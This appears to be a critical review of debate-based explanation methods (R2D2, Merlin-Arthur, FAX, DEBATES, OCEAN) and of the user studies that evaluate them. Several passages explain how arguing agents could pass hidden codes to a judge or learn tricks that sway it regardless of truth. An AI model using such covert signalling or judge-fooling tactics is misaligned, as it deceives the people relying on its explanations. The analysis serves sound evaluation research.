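| Guarantee that the evidence is informative | Only for ideal players and independent words | Yes, if κ/α is small | None |

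R2D2's supporting agent argues that every triple is true, so it is in Merlin's position when the triple is true and in Morgana's when it is false. This gives some protection against codes, because the judge learns to discount paths that appear for both true and false triples.

However, Hildebrandt and colleagues prove no bound on how informative the paths are, and Wäldchen and colleagues show why their own bound doesn't carry over to debates in which the judge sees both sides at once. In a slightly simplified version of their counterexample, every ticket has two consecutive numbers. A ticket belongs to class A if the smaller number is odd, and to class B if it is even. Except at the ends of the range, each number appears on one ticket of each class. The number 3, for example, is on the A ticket (3, 4) and the B ticket (2, 3), so by itself it is no evidence for either class.

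Merlin always reveals the smaller number, and Arthur bases his answer on the smallest number he sees. In a debate, Morgana can only repeat Merlin's number or add the larger one, so Arthur is always right. But for the ticket (3, 4), the user sees Merlin offer "3" as evidence for class A, which is meaningless without the code. If Arthur judged each selection separately, Morgana could send the 4, and he would wrongly answer B.

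R2D2's agents have little incentive to use such a code. But its judge is trained only on verdicts that combine all six paths, so training doesn't penalise the judge when a misleading path, taken alone, would lead it to the wrong verdict.

Researchers could measure something like soundness for R2D2 by giving the judge only the supporting agent's paths for false triples and counting how often it accepts them. The published test with one agent's arguments removed doesn't measure this, because it pools true and false triples. Researchers would also need to let the judge abstain, perhaps by treating scores between 0.4 and 0.6 as "don't know", because the judge now has to call a triple true or false even when both agents find almost nothing about an obscure entity.

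### One side or two before a model judge

An opponent may also help a judge when there is no code to prevent. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) compared one-sided and two-sided arguing on 433 questions about short stories, each with a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. The arguing models, based on Meta's small Llama 3 8B, could read the story, but the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the quotes they chose.

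| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Speeches for one answer, which was correct half the time | 68% |
| Speeches for each answer separately, with the two judgments averaged | 72% |
| Speeches for both answers side by side, with no replies | 75% |
| A debate in which each side saw the other's opening before its second speech | 77% |

Arnesen and colleagues give three reasons why one-sided arguing did worse. First, the judge had no information about how strong the case for the other answer was, which would explain the rise from 68% to 72%. Second, it couldn't compare the two cases directly, which would explain the rise to 75%. Third, a model trained to argue without an opponent can learn tricks that work on the judge whether or not the answer is correct.

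There is some evidence for such tricks. During training, the debaters came to quote 96% more words from the story and the lone advocates 70% fewer, though the second trend was barely significant. The lone advocates also became repetitive, and 98% of the material they quoted in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, but training the lone advocates brought no clear improvement.

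Replies seem to have mattered little, since judgments were equally accurate when debates had only one round and nobody could reply. This is mildly encouraging for R2D2, whose agents can't reply to each other either. But the result comes from small models debating on one kind of reading test, and stronger models might make better use of replies.

The 68% may also make one-sided explanations look worse than they are in practice. The lone advocate defended the wrong answer half the time, but a classifier that explains its own verdict is usually right more than half the time, so its verdict is some evidence of the correct answer.

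R2D2 falls between these set-ups. Its judge evaluates both sides together, as in the version that reached 75%, but each agent earns its reward for paths that the judge scores alone, much like the lone advocates. That could encourage the same kind of tricks. Unlike in the story experiment, though, the judge keeps learning from true labels while the agents train, so it can learn to discount such tricks.

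## Can opposing agents explain a classifier that has already been trained?

R2D2, CAR and the Merlin-Arthur classifiers explain only judges that train alongside their agents. *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (Kori, Rago and Toni, 2025) introduces FAX, a method intended to explain networks that have already been trained to classify photographs. FAX leaves the network unchanged and adds two agents. If the network labels a photograph "cat" and ranks "dog" second, one agent argues for cat and the other for dog, and each points to regions of the image.

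### Attacks, supports and changes of mind

FAX takes its vocabulary from computational argumentation, a field that represents discussions as graphs. A bipolar argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and two lists of argument pairs, called attacks and supports. One argument counts against the other in an attack and for the other in a support. No pair can be on both lists. In R2D2's debate about Feynman, the path through Queens would support the claim that he was American, and the path to Tajikistan would attack it.

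*Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (Rago, Li and Toni, 2023) uses such frameworks to model a conversation between a machine and a person who disagree, for example about a film recommendation. Each side has a private framework and gives every argument a starting score between 0 and 1. The formula that ART applies to a claim then adjusts each argument's score for the arguments that attack or support it. A final score above 0.5 is a positive stance, and one below 0.5 is negative. The two sides reveal attacks and supports until their stances match or they give up.

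In one of the paper's examples, a person gives a claim a starting score of 0.6 and knows one argument for it, with strength 0.6, and one against it, with strength 0.32. The claim's score is therefore:

0.6 + (0.6 − 0.32) · (1 − 0.6) = 0.712

The machine, which rejects the claim, now offers a new argument that supports the existing argument against the claim. If the person gives the new argument a weak score of 0.2, the claim drops only to 0.648. If the person accepts the new argument fully, the claim drops to 0.432, and the person now rejects it too. The effect of an argument therefore depends on how much the person trusts it, which the machine can't observe.

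Rago and colleagues tested several ways of choosing arguments, but only in a simulation. A program took the human's place and scored new arguments at random. In some runs, it subtracted a constant from the scores to imitate confirmation bias. The strongest argument was not always the most effective in these simulations.

They also assumed that both sides read arguments in the same way, so if one considers something an attack, the other does too. FAX drops this assumption, which is why its exchanges are called "free". Kori and colleagues give the example of two agents choosing a restaurant. One objects to a pizzeria because it puts pineapple on its pizza, but the other likes pineapple and counts this in the pizzeria's favour. With images, one agent may point to a patch of fur as evidence for "dog", while the other finds that the same patch makes "cat" more likely.

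### How the agents debate an image

The immediate forerunner of FAX is Visual Debates, a method from the same group. Kori, Glocker and Toni (2022), in *Explaining Image Classification with Visual Debates*, illustrate it with a photograph of a cat. One player points to the pointed ears and later to the eyes, and the other points to the fur and then to the forehead and nose, which could also belong to a dog. The game is zero-sum. Part of the payoff comes from a final check, in which a surrogate of the classifier receives only the features from the debate. A player gains if its claim matches the surrogate's prediction and the opponent's doesn't. The paper's abstract lists four measures of success, which are faithfulness, completeness, consensus and split ratio. All four are automatic, so they can't show whether the debates help anybody understand a classifier.

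FAX keeps the surrogate but gives each class its own features and its own agent:

1. FAX treats the trained network as two parts. The extractor turns an image into a set of feature vectors, and the final stage turns those vectors into a class. FAX keeps the extractor and imitates the final stage.
2. It learns a codebook for each class, which is a short list of typical feature vectors. When the network labels an image "cat", FAX replaces each of the image's vectors with the nearest entry in the cat codebook.
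3. It trains a surrogate to predict the network's label from these entries.
4. It trains one agent for each class. For a new image, the agent for the network's top class becomes the supporting agent, and the agent for the runner-up becomes the opposing agent.
5. The agents take turns, and each turn adds one entry from the agent's own codebook. The supporting agent goes first.
6. The debate ends when the two agents agree, or when a new entry is, on average, too similar to the earlier ones to add much.

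Unlike in R2D2, each agent considers everything both sides have shown so far, so its choices can respond to the opponent's.

Each agent also has a private classifier that uses the entries shown so far to estimate the probability that the network's label is right. When the opponent adds an entry, the agent compares its confidence before and after. For example, if the opposing agent shows some fur and the supporting agent's confidence in "cat" falls from 0.80 to 0.72, the supporting agent records an attack of strength 0.08. If its confidence rises to 0.85 instead, it records a support of strength 0.05.

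Kori and colleagues prove that in FAX a new attack never raises an agent's confidence and a new support never lowers it. This property makes the debates easier to read, but it reveals little about the network, because the agent labels each entry an attack or a support according to whether its confidence fell.

The agents learn by REINFORCE, as in R2D2, from the following reward:

reward = initial stance · current confidence in the network's label

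The initial stance is +1 for the supporting agent and −1 for the opposing agent. A supporting agent with a confidence of 0.8 therefore earns 0.8, and an opposing agent with a confidence of 0.3 earns −0.3. The most an opposing agent can earn is 0, when it is certain that the network's label is wrong.

The reward depends on the agent's own confidence, not its opponent's. Each agent's private classifier scores that agent's arguments, whereas R2D2 uses a shared judge, and an additional training term pushes each agent towards its assigned class. An agent could therefore learn to choose entries that change its own classifier's output but have little effect on the surrogate or the original network.

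### The comparison with heat maps

Kori and colleagues tested FAX on two sets of photographs, one of animal faces (AFHQ) and one of human faces (FFHQ). For a standard network called DenseNet-121, they compared it with Grad-CAM, LIME, a version of SHAP, and DeepLIFT, which traces differences in a network's activity back to the input. They used two measures:

- Completeness is the share of test images on which the surrogate, given only the entries from the debate, predicts the same class as the network.
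- Correctness is the share of test images on which the surrogate, given the entries for the whole image, predicts the true class.

The results for normally trained networks were:

| | Animals: completeness | Animals: correctness | Human faces: completeness | Human faces: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAX | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
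| SHAP | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

FAX scored highest in every column, though its lead in correctness on animals is small. Kori and colleagues count both measures as evidence of faithfulness and conclude that FAX is more faithful than the other methods.

Correctness compares the surrogate with the true labels, not with the network, so it doesn't measure faithfulness. A faithful surrogate should make the same mistakes as the network. If the network classifies 61% of images correctly, a perfect imitation would also score 0.61. A surrogate that scored 0.91 would be a less faithful imitation, even though it classified more images correctly.

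Completeness does compare the surrogate with the network. But a heat map has no surrogate and makes no prediction, and Kori and colleagues don't explain how they scored the four other methods. They may have shown the network only the highlighted part of each image. That would have put the heat maps at a disadvantage, because the network had never trained on photographs with most of the image missing, while FAX's surrogate had trained on codebook entries.

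Some of the low scores also look suspicious. Networks with random weights got 47% or 48% of the human faces right, which suggests that this task has two classes. If so, a coin flip would match the network's answer about half the time. But the four heat-map methods scored between 0.36 and 0.41 on completeness for the random DenseNet-121, and between 0.34 and 0.48 for one trained on partly false labels. Methods that score below chance may be uninformative, or the test may not have suited them.

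### How often can the surrogate agree with the network?

The published figures allow a check that Kori and colleagues didn't make. They used normal networks, networks with random weights, and networks they call biased, which they trained on data with 10% of the labels switched at random. On human faces, the biased DenseNet-121 had an accuracy of 0.61, and its surrogate had a correctness of 0.91.

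Suppose both figures refer to the same 100 images with the same labels. The network is right about 61 of them and the surrogate about 91. They agree most often if the surrogate is right wherever the network is, which gives 61 agreements, and if both make the same mistake on all 9 images that the surrogate gets wrong. They can therefore agree on at most 70 images:

61 + 9 = 70

They must disagree on at least 30, yet the completeness in this setting is 1.00. In general, the highest possible agreement is 1 minus the difference between the network's accuracy and the surrogate's correctness. For all the DenseNet-121 networks, this gives:

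| | Network's accuracy | Surrogate's correctness | Highest possible agreement on whole images | Reported completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, normal | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Animals, biased | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Animals, random weights | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Human faces, normal | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Human faces, biased | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Human faces, random weights | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

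The last two columns don't strictly contradict each other, because the limit applies when the surrogate receives the entries for the whole image, whereas completeness uses only the entries from the debate. But it would be strange if the surrogate disagreed with the network on 30% of images when given all their entries, yet matched it on nearly all images when given only a handful.

One possible reason is that Kori and colleagues measured the biased network's accuracy on switched labels and the surrogate's correctness on the original ones. This can't explain the whole gap, since testing on data with 10% of the labels switched would lower accuracy by about 10 points at most, and accuracy on human faces fell from 0.92 to 0.61. It also doesn't explain the gap for the normally trained networks, which had no switched labels. On animals, the limit for the normal DenseNet-121 is 0.82 and the completeness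 is 0.99. The gap on human faces is larger still with ResNet-18, the other network in the experiments. The network's accuracy was 0.88 and the surrogate's correctness was 0.65, so they could agree on at most 77% of whole images, but completeness was again 0.99.

A second possible reason is a code like the one in the spam filter that passed on "Hello" or "Thanks". FAX looks up an image's features in the codebook of the class that the network predicted, so an entry from the cat codebook reveals that the network predicted "cat", whatever the entry looks like. The surrogate can't rely on this entirely, or it would match the network on whole images too. But in a debate, all the entries come from the codebooks of the network's top two classes, and the agent for the top class always goes first. Choosing the agents uses the network's answer, so the debate could pass that answer to the surrogate even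 if the displayed regions were unrelated to it.

Kori and colleagues don't test for such a code. They could swap the roles, so that the agent for the runner-up goes first, and check whether the surrogate's answer changes. Or they could use a single codebook for all classes, as Visual Debates did, so that the prediction would no longer be revealed just by which codebook an entry came from.

The table also shows that the animal network with random weights was right 32% of the time, while the surrogate trained to imitate it was right 55% of the time. The paper doesn't explain this gap, though a surrogate trained on essentially random predictions shouldn't be much more accurate than chance.

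### Do the agents agree in the end?

FAX has two further measures, which concern the agents and not the surrogate. Consensus is the share of images for which both agents end with the same view. The persuasion rate is the share for which the opposing agent ends with the view that the supporting agent had at the start. For DenseNet-121, the results were:

| | Normal | Biased | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
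| Animals: consensus | 24% | 44% | 26% |
| Animals: persuasion rate | 27% | 41% | 77% |
| Human faces: consensus | 42% | 54% | 9% |
| Human faces: persuasion rate | 33% | 50% | 38% |

With the normal animal network, three out of four debates ended in disagreement, although the network was right about 96% of the images. The agents' rewards encourage them to disagree, so a user can learn little from an unresolved debate about whether the network was uncertain. But a user who sees two agents fail to agree on whether an animal is a cat or a dog might reasonably conclude that the network was unsure, which is the problem of false balance again.

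It is also unclear whether high consensus is good. Kori and colleagues present these measures as tests of the debates' quality and describe the exchanges as a way to resolve conflicts. But they write that high values indicate leakage, meaning the codebook for one class contains information about another. Consensus and persuasion were higher for the biased networks than for the normal ones in every comparison, which is consistent with this interpretation.

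The figures don't fit their other conclusion, that agents reach less consensus and persuasion is rarer when the network has random weights. Across both architectures and both sets of images, consensus was higher with random weights than with normal training in two of four comparisons, and the persuasion rate was higher in three. The gap between the two measures was largest for the animal network with random weights, where the persuasion rate exceeded consensus by 51 percentage points. So for at least 51% of the images, the opposing agent adopted the supporting agent's first view, but the supporting agent had abandoned it by the end.

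### What a surrogate costs

Even a surrogate that always predicts the same class as the network may do so for different reasons. Suppose a network has learned to recognise cats by the carpet, because most of the cats in its training data were photographed indoors and most of the dogs outdoors. A surrogate that relies on pointed ears would agree with it on nearly every ordinary test photograph. A debate about the surrogate would show the user ears, and the user would wrongly trust the network to recognise a cat on a lawn.

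FAX has some protection against this because its surrogate uses the network's own extractor, unlike a surrogate that starts from the raw image. If the extractor doesn't capture ears, FAX's surrogate can't use them. But an extractor usually supplies many features that the final stage barely uses, and the surrogate may rely on those. Replacing each feature with the nearest codebook entry also discards detail that the network may have relied on.

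The surrogate is also trained only on the network's top choice, and not on its confidence or which class came second, according to the published loss function. The opposing agent has to argue for the runner-up, so the surrogate's training doesn't ensure that this agent's arguments reflect anything in the network.

The debate also depends on models other than the surrogate, because the agents use private classifiers to decide what counts as an attack or a support. When a user reads that the fur attacks "cat" with a strength of 0.08, the number describes the supporting agent's private classifier. The user has to assume that this classifier resembles the surrogate, and that the surrogate resembles the network.

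LIME also relies on a surrogate, but it runs the network itself on altered images, so it may detect when covering the carpet changes the network's answer. Researchers could test FAX in a similar way without a surrogate. After each debate, they could cover the displayed regions, run the original network again, and compare the change in its output with the change from covering random regions of the same size.

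Teoh, Glocker and colleagues (2025), a team that includes Kori and Toni, later reached a similar view. In *Transparent Visual Reasoning via Object-Centric Agent Collaboration*, they write that Visual Debates relied on surrogates, which limited both its faithfulness and how well people could interpret its features. Interpretation is a separate difficulty because codebook entries have no names. FAX can highlight the region of the image where an entry occurs, but the user has to guess whether the entry stands for an ear's shape, colour or edge. Kori and colleagues judged the highlighted regions to be meaningful and left expert labelling of them to future work.

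### Keeping the encoder and replacing the decision

Researchers can use trained networks without a surrogate by replacing only the last step. *Interpretable Image Classification Through an Argumentative Dialog Between Encoders* (Thauvin, Herbin and colleagues, 2024) presents DEBATES, a system built on two kinds of pretrained encoder, networks that turn images into vectors. The first agent proposes labels using an encoder that finds similar images in a labelled collection. The second agent uses an encoder that detects attributes such as "black head", and objects when they don't fit the proposed label.

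In the paper's simulated example, the system has to choose between two species of albatross:

| Proposed label | Arguments for | Arguments against |
|---|---|---|
| Laysan albatross | Two similar images show Laysan albatrosses, and none of the similar images has an orange beak | The bird seems to have an orange beak, unlike one of the Laysan images |
| Sooty albatross | One similar image shows a Sooty albatross | The bird has no black head, unlike that image |

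For each label, DEBATES subtracts the number of arguments against it from the number for it, then picks the label with the highest result. Laysan gets 3 − 1 = 2 and Sooty gets 1 − 1 = 0, so the answer is Laysan. The first agent's remark about beaks is a rebuttal because it disputes the attribute the second agent relied on.

Anyone can check this count by hand, so the explanation of the last step is faithful. But the encoders remain black boxes, so the dialogue doesn't explain why two images count as similar or why the system detected an orange beak. DEBATES also explains only its own decision, not that of an existing classifier, even one that uses the same encoder.

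The transparency didn't reduce accuracy. Thauvin and colleagues compared DEBATES with a simple vote among the five most similar images. On 200 bird species, accuracy rose from 68.72% to 70.29% with an older encoder and from 86.65% to 86.69% with a newer one. The latter gain amounts to two or three more birds classified correctly in a test set of almost 6,000. On flowers, accuracy rose from 80.92% to 83.67% with the older encoder and stayed at 99.67% with the newer one. The second agent adds little when one encoder is already much better than the other.

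The dialogues also helped the researchers find faults. By reading the arguments, they noticed that the older encoder treated all photographs of a bird held in a hand as similar, whatever the species. Removing 73 such images from the collection corrected only 13 errors. The researchers did this work themselves and didn't test whether other people could do it.

### Giving up the opponent as well

Teoh and colleagues trained a complete classifier, OCEAN, that explains its own decisions. It divides an image into objects, and two agents take turns choosing objects until both name the same class with more than 70% confidence. Each agent classifies the image using only the objects chosen so far. Both agents earn rewards for confidence in the true class, so they cooperate and neither argues against the answer.

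This design lowered accuracy. On computer-generated scenes in which the class depends on a rule, such as three spheres on the left side, OCEAN was right 77.6% of the time, compared with 86.7% for a classifier that used all the objects at once. In a harder test, on scenes without a misleading pattern from the training data, the figures were 52.6% and 85.6%.

Teoh and colleagues did run a user test. Participants saw only an explanation and had to guess which class the model had predicted, which is a form of forward simulation. The test used two sets of artificial images:

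| | Right guesses, Multi-dSprites | Right guesses, CLEVR-Hans7 | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCEAN | 100% | 100% | 4.5 |
| LIME | 92% | 100% | 4.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 73% | 96% | 3.8 |
| Gradient SHAP | 65% | 100% | 3.4 |

The result favours OCEAN, but the paper doesn't report the number of participants or how many of the predictions were wrong. If the model was right in most of the examples, participants could have worked out the true class from the visible objects without understanding the model. Each argument in OCEAN consists of an object and a claimed class, so if the display included the claims, participants could have read off the answer. OCEAN also explained its own predictions, while the other methods explained standard networks, so some of the difference may come from how easy each classifier was to predict.

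## What did the R2D2 survey ask people to do, and what did it show?

Hildebrandt and colleagues tested R2D2's arguments on people with an online quiz. Participants took the judge's role, reading six paths about an unnamed person and deciding whether a statement about that person was true. Their answers were correct 81.8% of the time. The researchers concluded that the arguments are informative and that the judge is aligned with human intuition. But every participant saw the same kind of arguments, so the quiz can't show how well people would have done without them.

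### Ten statements about unnamed people

The quiz had ten rounds, each about a statement from the FB15k-237 test data. The researchers replaced the subject's name with "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on, which put participants in much the same position as the judge, since the judge never receives the subject either. Five statements were true and five were false. The last column below gives the fact, out of the six on display, that seems most useful for deciding:

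| Statement | Truth | Most useful fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is female | True | Nominated for the Oscar for Best Actress |
| 2. Is an engineer | False | Is a writer |
| 3. Has Jewish ethnicity | True | Won an award for *The Pianist* |
| 4. Is Austrian | True | Born in Vienna |
| 5. Is a Calvinist | False | Is a Catholic |
| 6. Is a Methodist | True | Belongs to the Church of England |
| 7. Has the nationality Austrian Empire | False | Has the nationality England |
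| 8. Has Armenian ethnicity | False | Is a friend of Michael Jackson |
| 9. Is female | False | Won the award for Best Male Country Vocal Performance |
| 10. Is an author | True | Nominated for the Oscar for Best Original Screenplay |

The six facts appeared in random order, without any indication of which agent had supplied each one. After each answer, participants rated their confidence as "absolutely certain", "rather certain", "rather uncertain" or "absolutely uncertain (random guess)". In the instructions, they were warned that some facts were useless and that a person can have more than one nationality or religion. They were also asked not to look anything up, except unfamiliar words, and told that guessing was part of the game.

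Hildebrandt and colleagues write that filtering the arguments, ranking them by score or matching them to the agents would lead to a clearer outcome, but that they avoided these steps to keep the setting objective. This was a reasonable precaution, because sorting the arguments by the judge's scores would have shown participants part of the judge's assessment. But it also meant that nobody in the survey saw the explanation as a user would, with the arguments for the statement on one side and those against it on the other.

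The researchers sent out 109 invitations. The paper gives the number of participants as 44 and its supplement gives it as 45, but the share of correct answers rounds to 81.8% either way (360 of 440 or 368 of 450).

### The question about Margaret Thatcher

Most participants got only one statement wrong, the claim that Person 6 was a Methodist. The six facts were:

- Person 6 was a prime minister, a position that also exists in Vietnam.
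- Person 6 was a scientist, like Stephen Hawking.
- Friedrich Hayek influenced Person 6.
- Person 6 belonged to the Church of England.
- Person 6 was Caucasian, which is a risk factor for testicular cancer.
- Person 6 held a government position in the United Kingdom, where *X-Men: First Class* was released.

Person 6 is Margaret Thatcher, who was a Methodist and later a member of the Church of England. The agents couldn't cite her Methodism because the researchers had removed the test triples from the graph. Her membership in the Church of England was the only fact left about her religion. For most people, that would be good evidence against Methodism, but here it led both the majority and the judge to the wrong answer.

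The warning about multiple religions was of little use here, because participants could learn from it that a member of the Church of England might also have been a Methodist, but not whether this person was. Someone who recognised a British prime minister with a scientific background, and remembered that she grew up as a Methodist, could have answered correctly. That answer would have differed from the judge's because it relied on information the judge didn't have.

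### How strong are the results?

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| All answers correct | 81.8% |
| Correct when "absolutely" or "rather" certain | 89% |
| Correct when "absolutely" or "rather" uncertain | 68.4% |
| Majority votes correct | 9 of 10 |
| Majority votes that matched the judge | 10 of 10 |

Going by the first three figures, participants felt certain about roughly 65% of their answers, since 0.65 · 89 + 0.35 · 68.4 is about 81.8. Their confidence was a fairly good guide to whether they were right. Some of the gap in accuracy between certain and uncertain answers would appear in any quiz with both easy and hard questions, because people tend to be confident and correct about the easy ones.

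The majority was right on nine of the ten statements, which is unlikely to be luck. If each majority vote were a coin flip, the chance of getting nine or more right would be 11/1024, or about 0.011. But ten statements are a small sample, so the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion measured on few cases, is wide, running from about 0.60 to 0.98. On hundreds of similar statements, the majority might have been right on anything from three in five to nearly all of them. Inviting more people would not narrow this range, because it depends on the number of statements.

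Majority votes also overstate how accurate individual users are. If each of 45 people independently had a 60% chance of being right about a statement, the majority would be right about 91% of the time. Hildebrandt and colleagues use the majority votes to argue that people are approximately on par with the judge, but someone who uses R2D2 normally decides alone, so the individual accuracy of 81.8% is more relevant. This is close to the judge's 82.4% accuracy in the earlier workshop version, on a larger test with the same five relations as the quiz (gender, profession, nationality, ethnicity and religion). The comparison is only rough, because the two figures come from different statements and the workshop version was preliminary.

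The agreement between the majority and the judge is only weak evidence that they reason alike. Both were right about the same nine statements, but two good fact-checkers will agree whenever both are right, even if they reason in completely different ways. The only further evidence is that each made one mistake, on the same statement, which would happen one time in ten if the mistakes were random. And the Thatcher question would mislead almost anyone who took the Church of England as evidence, so making the same mistake there doesn't require much similarity in how people and the judge weigh evidence.

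### What else could explain the correct answers?

Coin-flipping is a weak baseline because people can often do better from the statement alone. Few celebrities are engineers, Calvinists or Armenians, and hardly any come from the Austrian Empire. A participant who saw no facts, believed that the unnamed celebrity was an author, gave the same answer to both questions about gender, and rejected everything else as too rare would get six out of ten right. Such a strategy is easy to pick after seeing the answers, so 60% isn't a reliable estimate of how people would have done without arguments. A reliable estimate would require a group that saw only the statements.

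Some participants may also have recognised the people described and answered from memory. For example, the Vienna-born director of *From Here to Eternity* is Fred Zinnemann, and the friend of Michael Jackson who acted in *Home Alone* is Macaulay Culkin. Knowledge that wasn't on the screen matters most for the statements about Jewish and Armenian ethnicity, where the facts contain almost no direct evidence but the majority was right both times. People could have rejected the Armenian statement because it seemed unlikely. For the Jewish one, they may have recognised Adrien Brody as the star of *The Pianist*, or remembered that the film is about a Jewish musician.

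Other facts nearly give away the answer. A nomination for Best Actress shows that somebody is female, and a birth in Vienna strongly suggests that somebody is Austrian. These facts are informative, so an agent should find them, but a random walk might find them too. Person 1 had nominations for Best Actress, Best Female Lead and Outstanding Lead Actress, so an agent that picked links at random could easily have landed on one of them. Without a group that saw random paths, we can't tell whether the trained agents' facts were better than randomly chosen ones.

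The survey also had no group that saw only one agent's arguments, so we can't tell from it whether the opposing agent helped. Respondents might have done just as well in the quiz with six paths from a single agent that looked for relevant facts. Hildebrandt and colleagues call their results encouraging and plan a larger, controlled study with other baselines.

The survey therefore suggests that people who read R2D2's paths can usually tell whether a statement about a celebrity is true, and that they have some sense of when they might be wrong. The arguments may be informative, but the quiz didn't measure how much they add.

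### What can a user test measure?

Even with perfect control groups, the quiz would have measured only whether the arguments are informative, not whether users understand the judge. There are at least five things that a user test of R2D2 could measure:

| What the test measures | What participants do | What a good result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the task | Decide whether Person 6 was a Methodist | The arguments are informative about the truth |
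| Forward simulation | Predict whether the judge will accept the statement | Participants can anticipate the judge |
| Prediction under changed inputs | Predict the judge's answer after the Church of England path is removed | Participants know which arguments matter to the judge |
| Appropriate reliance | See the judge's answer and accept or overrule it | Participants can tell when to trust the judge |
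| Self-reported clarity | Rate how well the arguments explain the answer | Participants feel that they understand |

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed testing explanations by forward simulation, in which ordinary people predict the model's output "regardless of the true output". This condition matters for the Thatcher question because a participant who knows about her Methodist childhood and understands the judge should answer "true" when asked about Thatcher and "false" when asked about the judge.

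Doshi-Velez and Kim also sort evaluations by how close they are to real use. Application-grounded tests have real users do a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded tests give people a simplified task, and functionally grounded tests use no people. The R2D2 survey is human-grounded, and the experiment that left out one agent's arguments is functionally grounded. An application-grounded test would need people who maintain a knowledge graph for a living, and would measure whether they correct more errors with R2D2 than without it.

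Success on one kind of test doesn't carry over reliably to the others. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) showed this with pictures of food. A simulated AI judged whether at least a certain share of the nutrients on a plate was fat, and was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either pictures of similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. One group of participants predicted the AI's answers, and another made their own decisions with its help.

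The people who predicted the AI's decisions were equally accurate with both kinds of explanation, and most of them preferred the similar plates. The people who made their own decisions preferred the lists of ingredients, but when the AI was wrong, they got 63% of the answers right with the similar plates and only 48% with the lists. So testing only predictions would not have revealed this difference in people's decisions, and choosing the explanation that the decision-makers preferred would have meant choosing the worse one.

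Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is effort. People must study an AI's explanations to predict its answer, but they can make a decision by skipping the explanations and accepting the answer. The same could happen with R2D2. Participants had to read the paths in the quiz because they had nothing else to base their answers on. A busy curator who also sees the judge's answer might not read them.

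### How to test whether people can predict a model

The most serious pitfall of forward simulation, which came up in OCEAN's user test, is that people can predict a model that is usually right just by working out the true answer. In the quiz, a participant who knew the truth about all ten people would have matched the judge nine times without understanding it at all.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a test that avoids this. They chose inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them, with equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. A participant who always gives the true answer, or always says "positive", then scores 50%. Their forward test had four phases:

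1. Participants study 16 examples with the true labels and the model's predictions, but without explanations.
2. They predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They study the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predict the model's output for the inputs from phase 2 again.

The survey measures the effect of the explanations as the change from phase 2 to phase 4. Participants never see an explanation for an input whose output they have to predict, because many explanations reveal the output. LIME, for example, includes a predicted probability. But participants then have to remember what they learned, and some found this hard.

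In a second test, participants saw an input, the model's prediction for it and a slightly altered version of the input, then predicted the model's output for the altered version. This is now usually called counterfactual simulation, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) still distinguishes between the two tests. Doshi-Velez and Kim's version is more demanding, because people must say what would have to change for the model to give a different answer.

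Hase and Bansal also asked participants how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did", and found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. They collected more than 2,100 answers from 32 students, but split them over so many conditions that the estimated effect of each method had a margin of error of about 8 to 13 percentage points.

Not every later study has made half of its examples model errors. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants first classified 20 texts from each of two datasets without explanations, then saw explanations and predicted the model's output. The first round is a useful baseline, but the models were right on 80% to 90% of these texts, so a participant who classified every text correctly would also have predicted the models' output 80% to 90% of the time.

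Researchers who replace the participants with language models face the same problem. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. Half of the outputs were correct and half were incorrect, so always giving the true answer would score 50%. But on several datasets the language models scored over 70% without seeing any examples or explanations, so they matched at least 40% of the classifiers' errors just by trying to classify the texts themselves. Adding explanations changed their predictions only a little.

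Hiding the names of the classes led to a different problem, because the best "explanation" was then one that gave the real name of the predicted class, which reveals nothing about how the classifier works. Similarly, the quiz included the nomination for Best Actress, which almost gives away the answer to "is female". Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases where the model is wrong, choosing tasks that can't easily be solved from general knowledge, and adding a deliberately uninformative explanation that leaks the label, to check whether it scores well. They used language models of up to about 15 billion parameters that didn't reason before answering, so larger ones may behave differently. A large model would probably also recognise Thatcher from the six facts, which makes it a poor substitute for a person in this test.

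*In the Heart of the Beholder* (Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, July 2026) gives advice on testing logical explanations with users, based on eight of the researchers' own studies. In one study, one group of students saw no explanation and two other groups each saw a different kind. The researchers calculated that they needed 158 participants but recruited only 63, and every group averaged about 21 points out of 24. The task was so easy that an explanation had little room to help. The researchers recommend pilot studies to catch such problems, a mix of easy and hard questions, and supervised sessions in which an experimenter can notice misunderstandings. They also warn that familiar topics let participants rely on what they already know, as the celebrities in the R2D2 quiz probably did.

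### A better study of R2D2

A better study would ask participants two questions about each statement: "Is it true?" and "What did the system answer?" The second question would provide the main measure, because the survey has no data on it and it comes closest to testing the claim that users can understand the judge's decision. Half of the participants could answer the questions in reverse order, in case one answer influences the other.

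Participants would belong to one of five groups:

| Group | What participants see |
|---|---|
| A | The statement only |
| B | The statement and six random paths |
| C | The statement and six paths from the supporting agent |
| D | The statement and three paths from each agent, unlabelled |
| E | The statement and three paths from each agent, labelled by side |

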